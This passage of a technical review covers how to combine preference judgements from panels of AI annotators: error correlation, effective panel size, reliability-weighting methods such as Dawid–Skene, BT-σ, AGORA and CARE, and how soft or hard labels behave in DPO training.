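A larger set of preference tests gives a wider range of correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench's second version:

| Panel | Average member's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
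|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the small models barely changed the correlation among the six large models' errors. The errors of large and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, which is why mixing them doubled the effective number of annotators.

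But the panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate. A high effective number is little use if the annotators are poor, because it measures only how far averaging reduces their errors. On 300 pairs about safety, where the large models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the top three. That difference could be due to chance.

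Acharya and colleagues justified panels of three using a formula for the ceiling that requires correlations between annotators' errors, but they put in the average correlations between annotators' scores, which were 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Two annotators who both recognise good responses have correlated scores even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, if true quality and each annotator's independent error have equal variance, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the errors have a correlation of 0. Acharya and colleagues attribute the higher UltraFeedback figure to its GPT-4 reference labels, but those labels aren't used to calculate the correlation between annotators' scores.

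They also report whether two annotators tend to land within a set distance of the reference score on the same items, which is closer to error correlation. This measure ranged from 0.45 to 0.53, which would make three annotators worth about 1.5 independent ones. The estimate is still approximate because the measure ignores the direction of errors.

Their test of panel size is more direct. RMSE fell sharply as panels grew from one annotator to three, but adding a fourth mattered less than which annotators were included. This is consistent with a correlation of about 0.5 between annotators' errors, at which panels of one to four are equivalent to 1, 1.33, 1.50 and 1.60 independent annotators. They did not test larger panels, so the only evidence that the gains level off is the step from three to four.

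### A panel or the best single annotator?

If correlated annotators add so little, a developer might do better with one good model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using nine datasets with human judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They compared the median judgement of a panel of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with the judgements of the most accurate single annotator. They chose that annotator from the same three models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text.

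The median never beat the best annotator. It tied on one dataset and trailed by 0.2 to 12.8 percentage points on the others, and the gap was statistically significant on three. Adding Jev to the panel, asking for more reasoning or using larger models did not produce a clear win either. The annotators shared errors even when Jev was highly confident. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96% of the three language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50%, and their median matched it on 82.

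The largest deficit, on essays by language learners, is weak evidence about preference labels. All the annotators gave these essays much lower scores than the human raters did, though the gap was smaller for Gemini. An offset like this would mostly cancel in a comparison of two essays.

The comparison also favours the single annotator, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best one using the same items they scored it on. A developer might have chosen Gemini anyway, since it was the most accurate on seven of the nine datasets. But a developer who chose Luna would have scored about 39% on HelpSteer 2, compared with 46% for the median and 54% for Gemini.

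Kohli's data show the same difficulty. The nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on SNLI, but a developer who chose it for that reason would have got 68.3% on MNLI, almost 4 points below the panel.

Kohli reconciles these results with those of Verga and colleagues by saying that the advantage of their panel, PoLL, was over the average annotator. But PoLL also beat its best member in ranking chatbots and, narrowly, on two of three question-answering datasets. Haiku was the best member on two of the three datasets, and Command R was the best on the other.

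A panel can beat every one of its members even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations with an effective number of only 2.6, and the panel still outperformed each of them. Whether a panel beats its best annotator depends on how far that annotator is ahead of the others. As a rough guide for averaged scores, the best annotator beats the panel if its error variance is below $1/N_{\text{eff}}$ of the typical member's. This threshold is about 46% for an effective number of 2.18, and would be about 11% for nine independent annotators.

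A single strong annotator can outperform a panel that excludes it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) formed panels of large models to judge Korean answers but left out GPT-4o, the best annotator overall. Adding models helped slightly, but the panels stayed below GPT-4o alone. Son and colleagues attributed this to overlap between the models, citing a variance inflation factor that rose from 10 to 17 as the panels grew. That factor tends to rise whenever models are added, so GPT-4o's absence is at least as good an explanation.

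### Choosing annotators and deciding when to stop

The developer needs a sample with trusted human labels to find out which case applies. The procedure is:

1. Run every candidate annotator on the labelled pairs, with the same prompts, offset corrections and two-order check as in the final pipeline.
2. Record each annotator's error on each pair as the probability it gave to the wrong response, or as 1 or 0 if it gives only a winner. Calculate the correlation between every two annotators' errors.
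3. Start with the most accurate annotator. At each step, add the candidate that most reduces the error of the combined judgement.
4. Calculate the effective number after each addition, and stop when it levels off.
5. Compare the panel with its best member on labelled pairs that played no part in the selection. If the single annotator wins, use it.

Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300 items, but the models in that estimate were wrong about a third of the time. More accurate annotators require a larger sample because they make fewer errors. An annotator with 92% accuracy makes only 24 errors on 300 pairs. For the three strongest models in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, even 400 pairs left a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68 for the correlation. The labels don't have to be perfect, since flipping up to 10% of them at random moved the correlation in the ten-annotator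 panel only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Step 3 can favour a less accurate annotator. Two annotators with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ have an average with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

Suppose the first annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging its scores with those of a second annotator whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the first's lowers the variance to 0.88. If the second annotator instead has a standard deviation of 1.3 and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.74, so the weaker annotator is the better addition.

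Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They took the five or seven most accurate models on each of four datasets and replaced at most two. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of their diversity by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. These small accuracy gains are one reason step 5 uses fresh labels. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a similar search that adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers give the most new information about the right label.

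Knowing which company developed each model is a poor substitute for measuring how correlated their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Kohli found a difference of only 0.05 on MNLI, where the three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies. Taking the best model from each of the seven families gave an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

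For step 4, if all the correlations are equal, going from $N$ annotators to $N+1$ raises the effective number by

$$\frac{1-\rho}{\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]\big[1+N\rho\big]}$$

When the correlation between annotators' errors is 0.4, the second annotator adds the equivalent of 0.43 independent annotators, the third 0.24, the fourth 0.15 and the fifth 0.10. Most developers would stop at three or four and spend the rest of the budget on labelling more pairs. At a correlation of 0.1, the fifth annotator still adds 0.49 and is probably worth paying for.

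The average correlation can miss two kinds of shared error. Hossain and colleagues showed that when errors are concentrated in one group of annotators, the average can fall while the majority vote gets worse. If five of nine annotators misjudge computer code in the same way, they outvote the other four on every pair affected, so the developer should also check the correlations between individual annotators. Correlation also does not detect an error that is the same on every pair. If people preferred the shorter response in every labelled pair, a constant bonus for length would not show up in $\rho$. The sample should therefore include pairs in which people preferred the longer response as well as pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, and the developer should compare how often the panel and the human labellers choose the longer response.

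## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

The mean, median and trimmed mean treat every annotator alike, although annotators on a panel often differ widely in accuracy. A developer with trusted labels can measure these differences directly. Without trusted labels, agreement between annotators gives some evidence of accuracy, because more accurate annotators agree with each other more often when their mistakes are independent. Several methods use this pattern to estimate each annotator's reliability from the full set of judgements. They help most when some annotators are much more accurate than others, but they can also give the highest weights to annotators that share a bias.

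### Dawid and Skene's method

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published their method in 1979 for medical records on which observers disagreed. It describes each annotator by an error table, which lists how often the annotator gives each answer for each correct label. The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables:

1. Give each pair a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
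2. Treat those labels as correct and fill in each annotator's error table.
3. Use the tables to calculate a new probability for each label on each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A pair with a probability of 0.7 for Response 1 now counts as 0.7 of a pair in one row of the table and 0.3 in the other.

Suppose annotators A, B and C judge 100 pairs. The responses in each pair are in random order and mistakes are equally common in both directions, so each error table reduces to a single accuracy $p$. A vote then adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of the response it favours. This amount is 0 for an annotator with 50% accuracy, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%.

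| Votes | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| A and B agree, C differs | 21 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 21 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 11 |

A agrees with the majority vote in 89 pairs, and B and C each agree with it in 79. The table shows the estimates from that point on.

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right against both others |
|---|---|---|---|
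| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

B and C agree on only 58 pairs, but each agrees with A on 68. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is much more accurate. A's vote therefore outweighs the other two together (2.94 against 1.69), and the 11 labels on which B and C had outvoted A switch to A's choice. The expected accuracy of the labels rises from 89% to 95%. Two annotators would not have been enough, because their rate of agreement can't show which of them is better.

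In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) first applied the method to language-model annotators. It beat a majority vote on all three of their tasks, including predicting human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For two of the tasks, they had already used a few labelled examples to remove annotators that did little better than chance.

Later results are less consistent. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five sets of human preferences with panels of 11 to 20 small models. The method beat the majority vote by 10.5 percentage points on summaries and 2.9 on Chatbot Arena, but lost by 1.4 on Reddit replies and by 15 on both sets from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related comparisons.

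Some of the method's successes may not carry over to preference labels. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), ten models judged whether summaries were correct. Weighting them by estimated error rates raised accuracy from 56.1% with a plain vote to 73.7%. Since about half the summaries were wrong, the plain vote probably accepted or rejected nearly all of them. An error table can correct such leniency or strictness, but both already cancel when an annotator compares two responses. On the paper's other two tasks, weighting raised accuracy by 1.6 points for relevance and lowered it by 0.1 points for toxicity.

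### BT-σ: a reliability parameter for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair separately and ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one response. BT-σ, the model of Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, uses both the strength of preference and the links between comparisons. It adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

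Here $r_i$ is the hidden quality of response $i$, $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function as before, and $\sigma_k$ is the new parameter for annotator $k$. If one response's quality is higher by 1, an annotator with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ should give it an 88% probability of being better, and one with $\sigma_k = 2$ only 62%. The fit estimates all the qualities and $\sigma_k$ values together, without human labels. An annotator whose probabilities don't match the common ranking gets a large $\sigma_k$ and has less influence.

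If every annotator has the same $\sigma_k$, the fit is equivalent to averaging the annotators' probabilities first. If the values differ, the fit can break ties that averaging leaves. Suppose an annotator with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ gives Response 1 a probability of 0.30 and another with $\sigma_k = 2$ gives it 0.70. The average is 0.50, but the weighted fit puts Response 2 ahead by 0.29.

Qian and colleagues had eight small models compare every two of 16 summaries of the same article (SummEval), and every two of 6 replies in the same dialogue (Topical-Chat). These are the average rank correlations with human scores:

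| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average each response's probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, annotators weighted equally | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

About three quarters of the gain over simple averaging comes from fitting a single ranking, and the reliability parameter adds only 0.011 to 0.013. On SummEval, Gemma 2 9B alone reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so the weighted panel of eight did no better than its best member.

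Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use nearly the same model to rank chatbots. With ten annotators on Chatbot Arena data, weighting raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. They also prove that reversing every quality and the sign of every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit a good panel and a systematically backwards one equally well, so the model has to assume that annotators are better than chance.

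Most preference datasets have only one pair of responses per request, which gives BT-σ less evidence about each annotator's reliability. When a request has at least three responses, one annotator's judgements can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single pair can't show this inconsistency, so BT-σ can only compare annotators with one another. A developer with four responses per request, as in UltraFeedback, could collect all six comparisons in both orders, using 12 calls per annotator. Neither study tested BT-σ on isolated pairs.

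### AGORA: fewer parameters for small datasets

An error table has $K^2$ cells for a scale of $K$ points. Five annotators on a five-point scale have 125 cells between them, and with 50 items, 86% of those cells contain fewer than five observations. AGORA, the method that Ahn proposes, needs only $K$ parameters per annotator because it uses the order of the scores. If $\theta_i$ is the hidden quality of response $i$, the chance that annotator $j$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

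$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{jk})$$

The $K-1$ thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ describe how strict the annotator is. Suppose two annotators with $\alpha = 2$ score a response with $\theta = 0.5$. The lenient annotator, whose threshold for a score of 4 is −1, has an 88% chance of giving at least a 4, while the strict annotator, whose threshold is 2, has a 27% chance. A 4 from the strict annotator is therefore stronger evidence of quality, and the model corrects for such offsets between annotators without a separate step.

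The remaining parameter, $\alpha_j$, measures how sharply the annotator's scores respond to quality. An annotator with $\alpha_j = 0$ gives the same distribution of scores to good and bad responses, so its scores don't affect the quality estimates. An annotator's weight is roughly proportional to $\alpha_j^2$, and a prior pulls $\alpha_j$ towards zero for uninformative annotators.

Ahn compared the methods on the five-annotator panel described earlier, with these rank correlations:

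| Items scored | Dawid–Skene | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 1,600 | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.556 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| WMT22, all 19,725 | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| SummEval, 50 items | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 items | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| WMT22, 50 items | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

AGORA beats Dawid–Skene by 0.001 to 0.010 on the full sets and by 0.010 to 0.021 on 50 items. It beats the plain mean by 0.007 to 0.035, but it beats the trimmed mean by only 0.005 on 50 SummEval items.

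That panel suits weighting unusually well because it combines Claude with four weaker models. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five from a pool of 14 models. With 50 items, AGORA's average lead over the mean was 0.008 on SummEval, 0.003 on Topical-Chat and zero on WMT22. Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on all three.

Developers can check in advance whether their panel is uneven enough for weighting to help. For each annotator, they average its rank correlations with the other annotators, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. If three annotators average 0.6 and two average 0.3, the result is 0.31, and if all five are equal it is 0. Across 60 more random panels, this measure correlated with AGORA's gain over the mean at 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. Only 6 of the 60 were as uneven on SummEval as Ahn's main panel, which measured 0.29, and AGORA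 beat the mean on all six. The corresponding value for Topical-Chat was 0.15, so no single cutoff fits every task.

AGORA needs separate scores for each response, and Ahn notes that using comparisons instead would require a Bradley–Terry version. A developer could still get a preference label by comparing the estimated qualities of the two responses. On WMT22, AGORA ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly and Dawid–Skene 64.5%, both nearly three percentage points better than taking the mean. But AGORA and the mean both had a Kendall's $\tau_b$ of 0.342. This rank correlation adjusts for ties, so much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties.

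### When agreement is not reliability

All three methods give more weight to annotators who agree with a common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 pairs, A is right 90% of the time, while B and C always choose the padded response. The padded response is better in 70 pairs and worse in 30. B and C therefore agree with each other on all 100 pairs, and A agrees with them on 66.

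The majority vote follows B and C every time, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates their accuracy at 100% and A's at 66%. The second round changes nothing, because the method never overrules an annotator whose estimated error rate is zero. It reports 100% confidence in the final labels, but 70% of them are correct, whereas A alone would have been right on 90%.

BT-σ has a similar weakness. In Qian and colleagues' tests on SummEval, an annotator's estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely its judgements formed cycles, but only at 0.72 with its accuracy. An annotator that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, because ranking by length is always consistent. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement does not mean a shared bias has been removed.

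On the real panels, models that agreed more with the others tended to be more accurate. Across Ahn's 14 models, the learned weights correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each model matched human ratings. But both studies included weak models, whose mistakes may be more scattered. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models share more of their errors, which makes agreement among them less informative. Ahn's robustness tests added annotators that scored at random or reversed another annotator's scores, but none that shared a bias.

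Using several prompts with one annotator model causes the same problem. If a developer treats nine model–prompt combinations as nine separate annotators, the judgements from one model's three prompts will agree on the same mistakes and receive extra weight as a result. This is another reason to combine each model's judgements across prompts first, and then estimate one weight per model.

Balasubramanian and colleagues address false confirmation by adding a term for each pair of annotators that measures how much more often they agree than the correct label explains. In a constructed case with three annotators, a model that assumes independent errors gives one label a probability of 97%, even though it uses the exact error rates. The correct probability is 4%. The case is extreme because two of the annotators are wrong most of the time.

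Their results on real data are more persuasive. Compared with weights that assume independence, accuracy with ten annotators rose from 82.0% to 91.2% on relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% on toxicity and from 73.7% to 80.1% on summaries. These gains contrast with Kohli's finding that weighting recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. However, none of the three tasks involved preferences between responses. The full model also has to fit 45 such terms for each of the two labels, using 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items.

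### CARE: separating quality from length

CARE instead looks for the causes behind shared errors. It assumes that every score reflects the response's hidden quality and one or more other hidden factors, such as length. The method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the annotators' scores, which shows which annotators still move together after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into two parts:

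$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and records direct links between particular annotators. $L$ reflects a few hidden factors that affect many annotators. CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, treats the strongest factor in $L$ as quality and weights annotators by how closely their scores follow it.

CARE-Tensor, the version for categories and preferences, uses $S$ to sort annotators into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent. It then estimates each group's average score for every combination of hidden factors, such as a good concise response or a bad padded one. Suppose good responses average 7 and bad ones 4, but one group adds 2 points for padding and the other groups add nothing. A 6 from the first group and 4s from the others fit a bad padded response exactly, whereas a plain average would score that response above a bad concise one.

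This works only because the groups react differently to padding. CARE can't separate quality from a bias that affects every annotator equally. The proof for CARE-SVD also requires the factors to have orthogonal patterns of influence across annotators, which is impossible if quality and length both raise every annotator's score. And if length influences the scores more than quality does, choosing the strongest factor as quality will select length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings.

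They report that CARE cuts error by up to 26.8%, while *From Many Voices to One*, an earlier version of the work, gave 25.15%. The newer figure compares CARE-SVD with a majority vote on UltraFeedback scores. Compared with the plain average on the same data, the reduction is 9%. Across all six scoring datasets it ranges from 5% to 33%, but some of that may come from correcting offsets, which don't affect preferences. Accuracy on human preferences is a more relevant test:

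| Preference data | Average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, better response | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safer response | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Reddit replies | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beats the average on all five, while CARE-SVD does so on only two, so using the wrong version can be worse than averaging. These panels had at least 11 members. On Ahn's panel of five, CARE beat the average on all three full datasets but did slightly worse than the average on 50 Topical-Chat items.

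Zhao and colleagues also tested shared bias by adding emojis or a fake citation to responses without changing their meaning. The panel's average score moved by 0.51 points out of 10 for the emojis and 0.33 for the citation. With CARE-SVD, the score moved by 0.38 and 0.23, so about 70–75% of the effect remained.

### JudgeMoE: different weights for each item

An annotator may be reliable on some items and not on others. JudgeMoE therefore weights annotators separately for each item, using a small neural network that Liu, James and colleagues train on human scores. The network receives each annotator's score probabilities but not the response itself, so it can learn that an annotator is unreliable when its probability is split between 2 and 4, but not that it is unreliable on medical questions.

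Liu, James and colleagues tested six small models on ten combinations of dataset and score scale. JudgeMoE's average rank correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.341 for the best single annotator in each combination. The 95% interval for the difference included zero (−0.007 to 0.088), so the result was inconclusive. After they added six more combinations without changing the method, the average gain was 0.039, with a one-sided p-value of 0.009. Some combinations use the same items on two scales, so this evidence is weaker than 16 independent tests would be.

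The evidence for changing the weights from item to item is even weaker. A simpler rule gives each annotator one fixed weight, based on the size and correlation of its errors on labelled data. It trailed JudgeMoE by only 0.025 across the 16 combinations (one-sided p = 0.096). In the original ten combinations, the annotators' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, so six annotators provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. That leaves little room for any weighting to improve the labels.

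Learned weights can also fail when the panel changes. COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores. Adding it to a panel of three language models lowered JudgeMoE's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162, while combining the same four with equal weights gave 0.393. A developer who checked these options on validation data would have chosen COMET alone.

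### When to prefer a simple rule

With only 50 to 100 items, a mean or trimmed mean is usually safer than an error table. AGORA works better with small samples, but it offers little gain unless the annotators differ in reliability.

Weighting makes little difference when annotators are similarly reliable. With three annotators, a weighted vote can differ from a majority vote only if one annotator outweighs the other two together. If two are each right 75% of the time, the third has to be right more than 90% of the time to outweigh them. Below that, weighting changes the soft labels but doesn't change which response wins.

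Simple rules are also easier to audit. Anyone can check a pair's median from that pair's judgements alone, whereas learned weights depend on the whole dataset. Adding a batch or replacing an annotator can change the weights, which can change the labels of existing pairs even when they haven't been judged again. A developer who uses learned weights should save them with the labels and keep them fixed within each version of the dataset.

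The developer can check the learned weights against a labelled sample like the one used to choose the panel. If the annotators with the highest weights are not the most accurate on that sample, they probably received those weights because they share a bias. The developer can then set the weights from the accuracies measured on the sample or go back to equal weights.

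## Turning the combined judgement into training data

If the panel's combined judgement is a 0.60 probability that Response 1 is better, the developer can record Response 1 as the winner, train on 0.60 as a soft label, give the pair less weight than a clearer one, or drop the pair.

Recording a winner is the simplest option and still common. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one annotator, gpt-oss-120b, scores several responses to each request. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. This produces large score gaps, but each gap is partly noise. If eight responses are equally good and the annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 2.0 points on average. A panel equivalent to two independent annotators would reduce this to 1.4 points.

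### What a label of 0.6 does in training

Let $p$ be the panel's probability that Response 1 is better. Let $u$ be the log-odds that the model in training implies for the same pair. With a soft label, the DPO loss for the pair is

$$-\,p\,\ln\sigma(u) - (1-p)\,\ln\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta\,[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio defined in the first section. When $p$ is 1, the second term disappears and the ordinary loss remains. The pair pushes $u$ upwards with a strength of $p - \sigma(u)$.

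With a label of 1, this push is always positive, so training keeps widening the gap between the responses, though more and more weakly. With a label of 0.6, the push stops when the model's own probability reaches 0.6, at $u = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and reverses beyond that point, narrowing the gap. If β is 0.1, the two log-ratios differ by about 4 at that point, compared with 22 for a fitted probability of 0.9.

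Two other methods use 0.6 to set how much the pair counts, rather than as a target. One multiplies the ordinary loss by $2p-1$, which is 0.2 here. The other, geometric DPO, comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) and multiplies β by $2p-1$ inside the loss. The per-pair β in SP²DPO works in much the same way. The table shows the push towards Response 1 under each method.

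| Model's current probability for Response 1 | Label of 1 | 0.6 as a target | 0.6 as a weight on the loss | 0.6 in geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

At the start of training, the model gives each response a 0.50 probability of being preferred, and all three treatments of a combined judgement of 0.6 push that prediction a fifth as hard as a label of 1 would. If the prediction later rises above 0.6, only the method that uses 0.6 as a target pushes it back down. For a tie, a target of 0.5 pulls the model towards rating the two responses equally, while the other two methods ignore the pair.

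### Tests of soft and hard labels

The 2024 study of geometric DPO compared these choices on the same judgements. One annotator, PaLM 2 L, gave each pair a probability averaged over both response orders, and the hard labels were these probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. Most probabilities in the standard datasets were above 0.95, so soft labels were nearly the same as hard ones, and the experiments therefore also used pairs with probabilities nearer 0.5. The table shows how often PaLM 2 L preferred the trained model's response to its own.

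| Data | Hard label | Soft label as target | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, no labels above 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Everyday plans, more uncertain labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Using the soft label as a target did worse than using the hard label on five of the six datasets, and the gap was largest where uncertain labels were common. Geometric DPO beat the hard label on all six, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. The paper attributes the difference to how models generate text. Training on the soft label as a target teaches the model to reproduce the annotator's probabilities, and this gave the best average accuracy at predicting preferences, but a model that always writes its most likely response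 can still write a poor one.

This suggests using soft labels as targets for a reward model, as Lee and colleagues did, and as weights for DPO. The evidence is limited because PaLM 2 L both labelled the training data and graded the results, and because one annotator's probabilities may behave differently from a panel's.

Finer labels also improved reward models in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which compared labels with two, three or five levels and exact probabilities. Accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. According to the paper, the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference but merged the top two and discarded the rest. However, labelling more pairs can help more than using finer labels. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), an annotator model trained on 5,000 requests with ten judgements each did worse than one trained on a larger set of single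 judgements.

None of these studies compared soft and hard labels from a panel of AI annotators.

### Making the probability mean something

A soft label is only useful if 0.6 means roughly a 60% chance. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several sources for the number, including averaged votes, repeated calls and token probabilities, which can disagree. Suppose three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time. A 2–1 vote is then right 80% of the time, although the vote share is 67%, and a 3–0 vote is right 98.5% of the time, although the vote share is 100%. These accuracies change if the annotators share errors. Kohli's results showed that even a unanimous panel can be wrong too often to justify a label of 1.

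The developer can calibrate the panel's combined probability on pairs that also have human labels. The developer groups these pairs by the panel's probability and records, for each group, how often people preferred the response the panel favoured. If people agree with only 75% of the panel's 0.9 labels, those labels should become 0.75.

### Dropping pairs

With the same three annotators, keeping only unanimous pairs would raise label accuracy from 90% to 98.5% but discard 48% of the pairs. The discarded labels would still be right 80% of the time, so giving them less weight wastes less information than dropping them.

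AI annotators tend to split their votes on pairs that people also find debatable. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept pairs of grammatical corrections on which three AI annotators agreed and discarded those with a 2–1 vote. Human annotators reached a consensus on 31 of 50 kept pairs and 19 of 50 discarded ones, so the filter still kept many pairs (38%) on which people had no consensus. *PADMÉ* (2026) also found that its AI filters mostly removed pairs that divided people, but people's average confidence was about the same for kept and removed pairs.

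Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on can also strengthen a bias they share. If most of the panel favours longer responses, a padded response will often win unanimously, while a concise one will win only when some annotators choose it despite the bias. Dropping split votes then removes concise winners more often than padded ones. Before dropping anything, the developer should compare the lengths of the winning responses in the kept and discarded pairs.

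Some pairs are worth dropping even when the combined judgement clearly favours one response. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a report on text-recognition models, excludes pairs in which both responses are poor, because neither is a good example to learn from. This filter needs a score for each response, since a preference probability of 0.9 could describe a pair that deserves scores of 9 and 7 or one that deserves 3 and 1.

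### When the mean and median pick different winners

If three annotators put the probability that Response A is better than Response B at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, the mean is 0.60, which gives the label A, but the median is 0.45, which gives the label B. The labels differ because the mean depends on how strongly each annotator prefers a response, while the median falls on the majority's side even when the majority's preference is weak.

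The mean is better if the 0.95 reflects a flaw in B that only the first annotator noticed, and the median is better if the 0.95 is a gross error. A Huber estimate can favour either A or B, depending on the spread of ordinary judgements in the pilot. With a spread of 0.2, the estimate is 0.56 and A wins, but with a spread of 0.1, it is 0.49 and B wins.

An annotator that is always confident has too much influence on the mean. If its 0.95 verdicts are right only 60% of the time, calibrating them to 0.60 before averaging lowers the mean to 0.48, and B wins. Calibrating each annotator before averaging is therefore safer than calibrating only the mean.

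*BalancedDPO* (2025) argues for combining several reward functions by majority vote, because their scales differ and conflicting scores can cancel out during training. Probabilities already share a scale, though, and a weak training signal is appropriate when good annotators disagree about a close pair.

The choice between mean and median matters much less with soft labels. At the start of training, hard labels would push the model by 0.5 towards either A or B, depending on that choice, while soft labels of 0.60 and 0.45 would push it by 0.10 towards A or 0.05 towards B.

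### Disagreement about values

A minority judgement can be a mistake or a useful warning, but it can also reflect different values. Suppose two responses to a request for a joke differ in how they treat religion, and five annotators put the probability that the bolder joke is better at 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.15. The median is 0.75, which gives no sign that two annotators disagreed. The trimmed mean is 0.58 and the mean is 0.54. But five annotators who were all unsure could also average 0.54, so even the mean doesn't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty.

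Whether this loss matters depends on the annotators' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the developer's own judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority over how the model should behave. A robust rule suits the first two roles, in which an outlying judgement may be a misapplied instruction or bad evidence. In the third role, annotators represent people with a right to a say, and the same rule ignores those in the minority.

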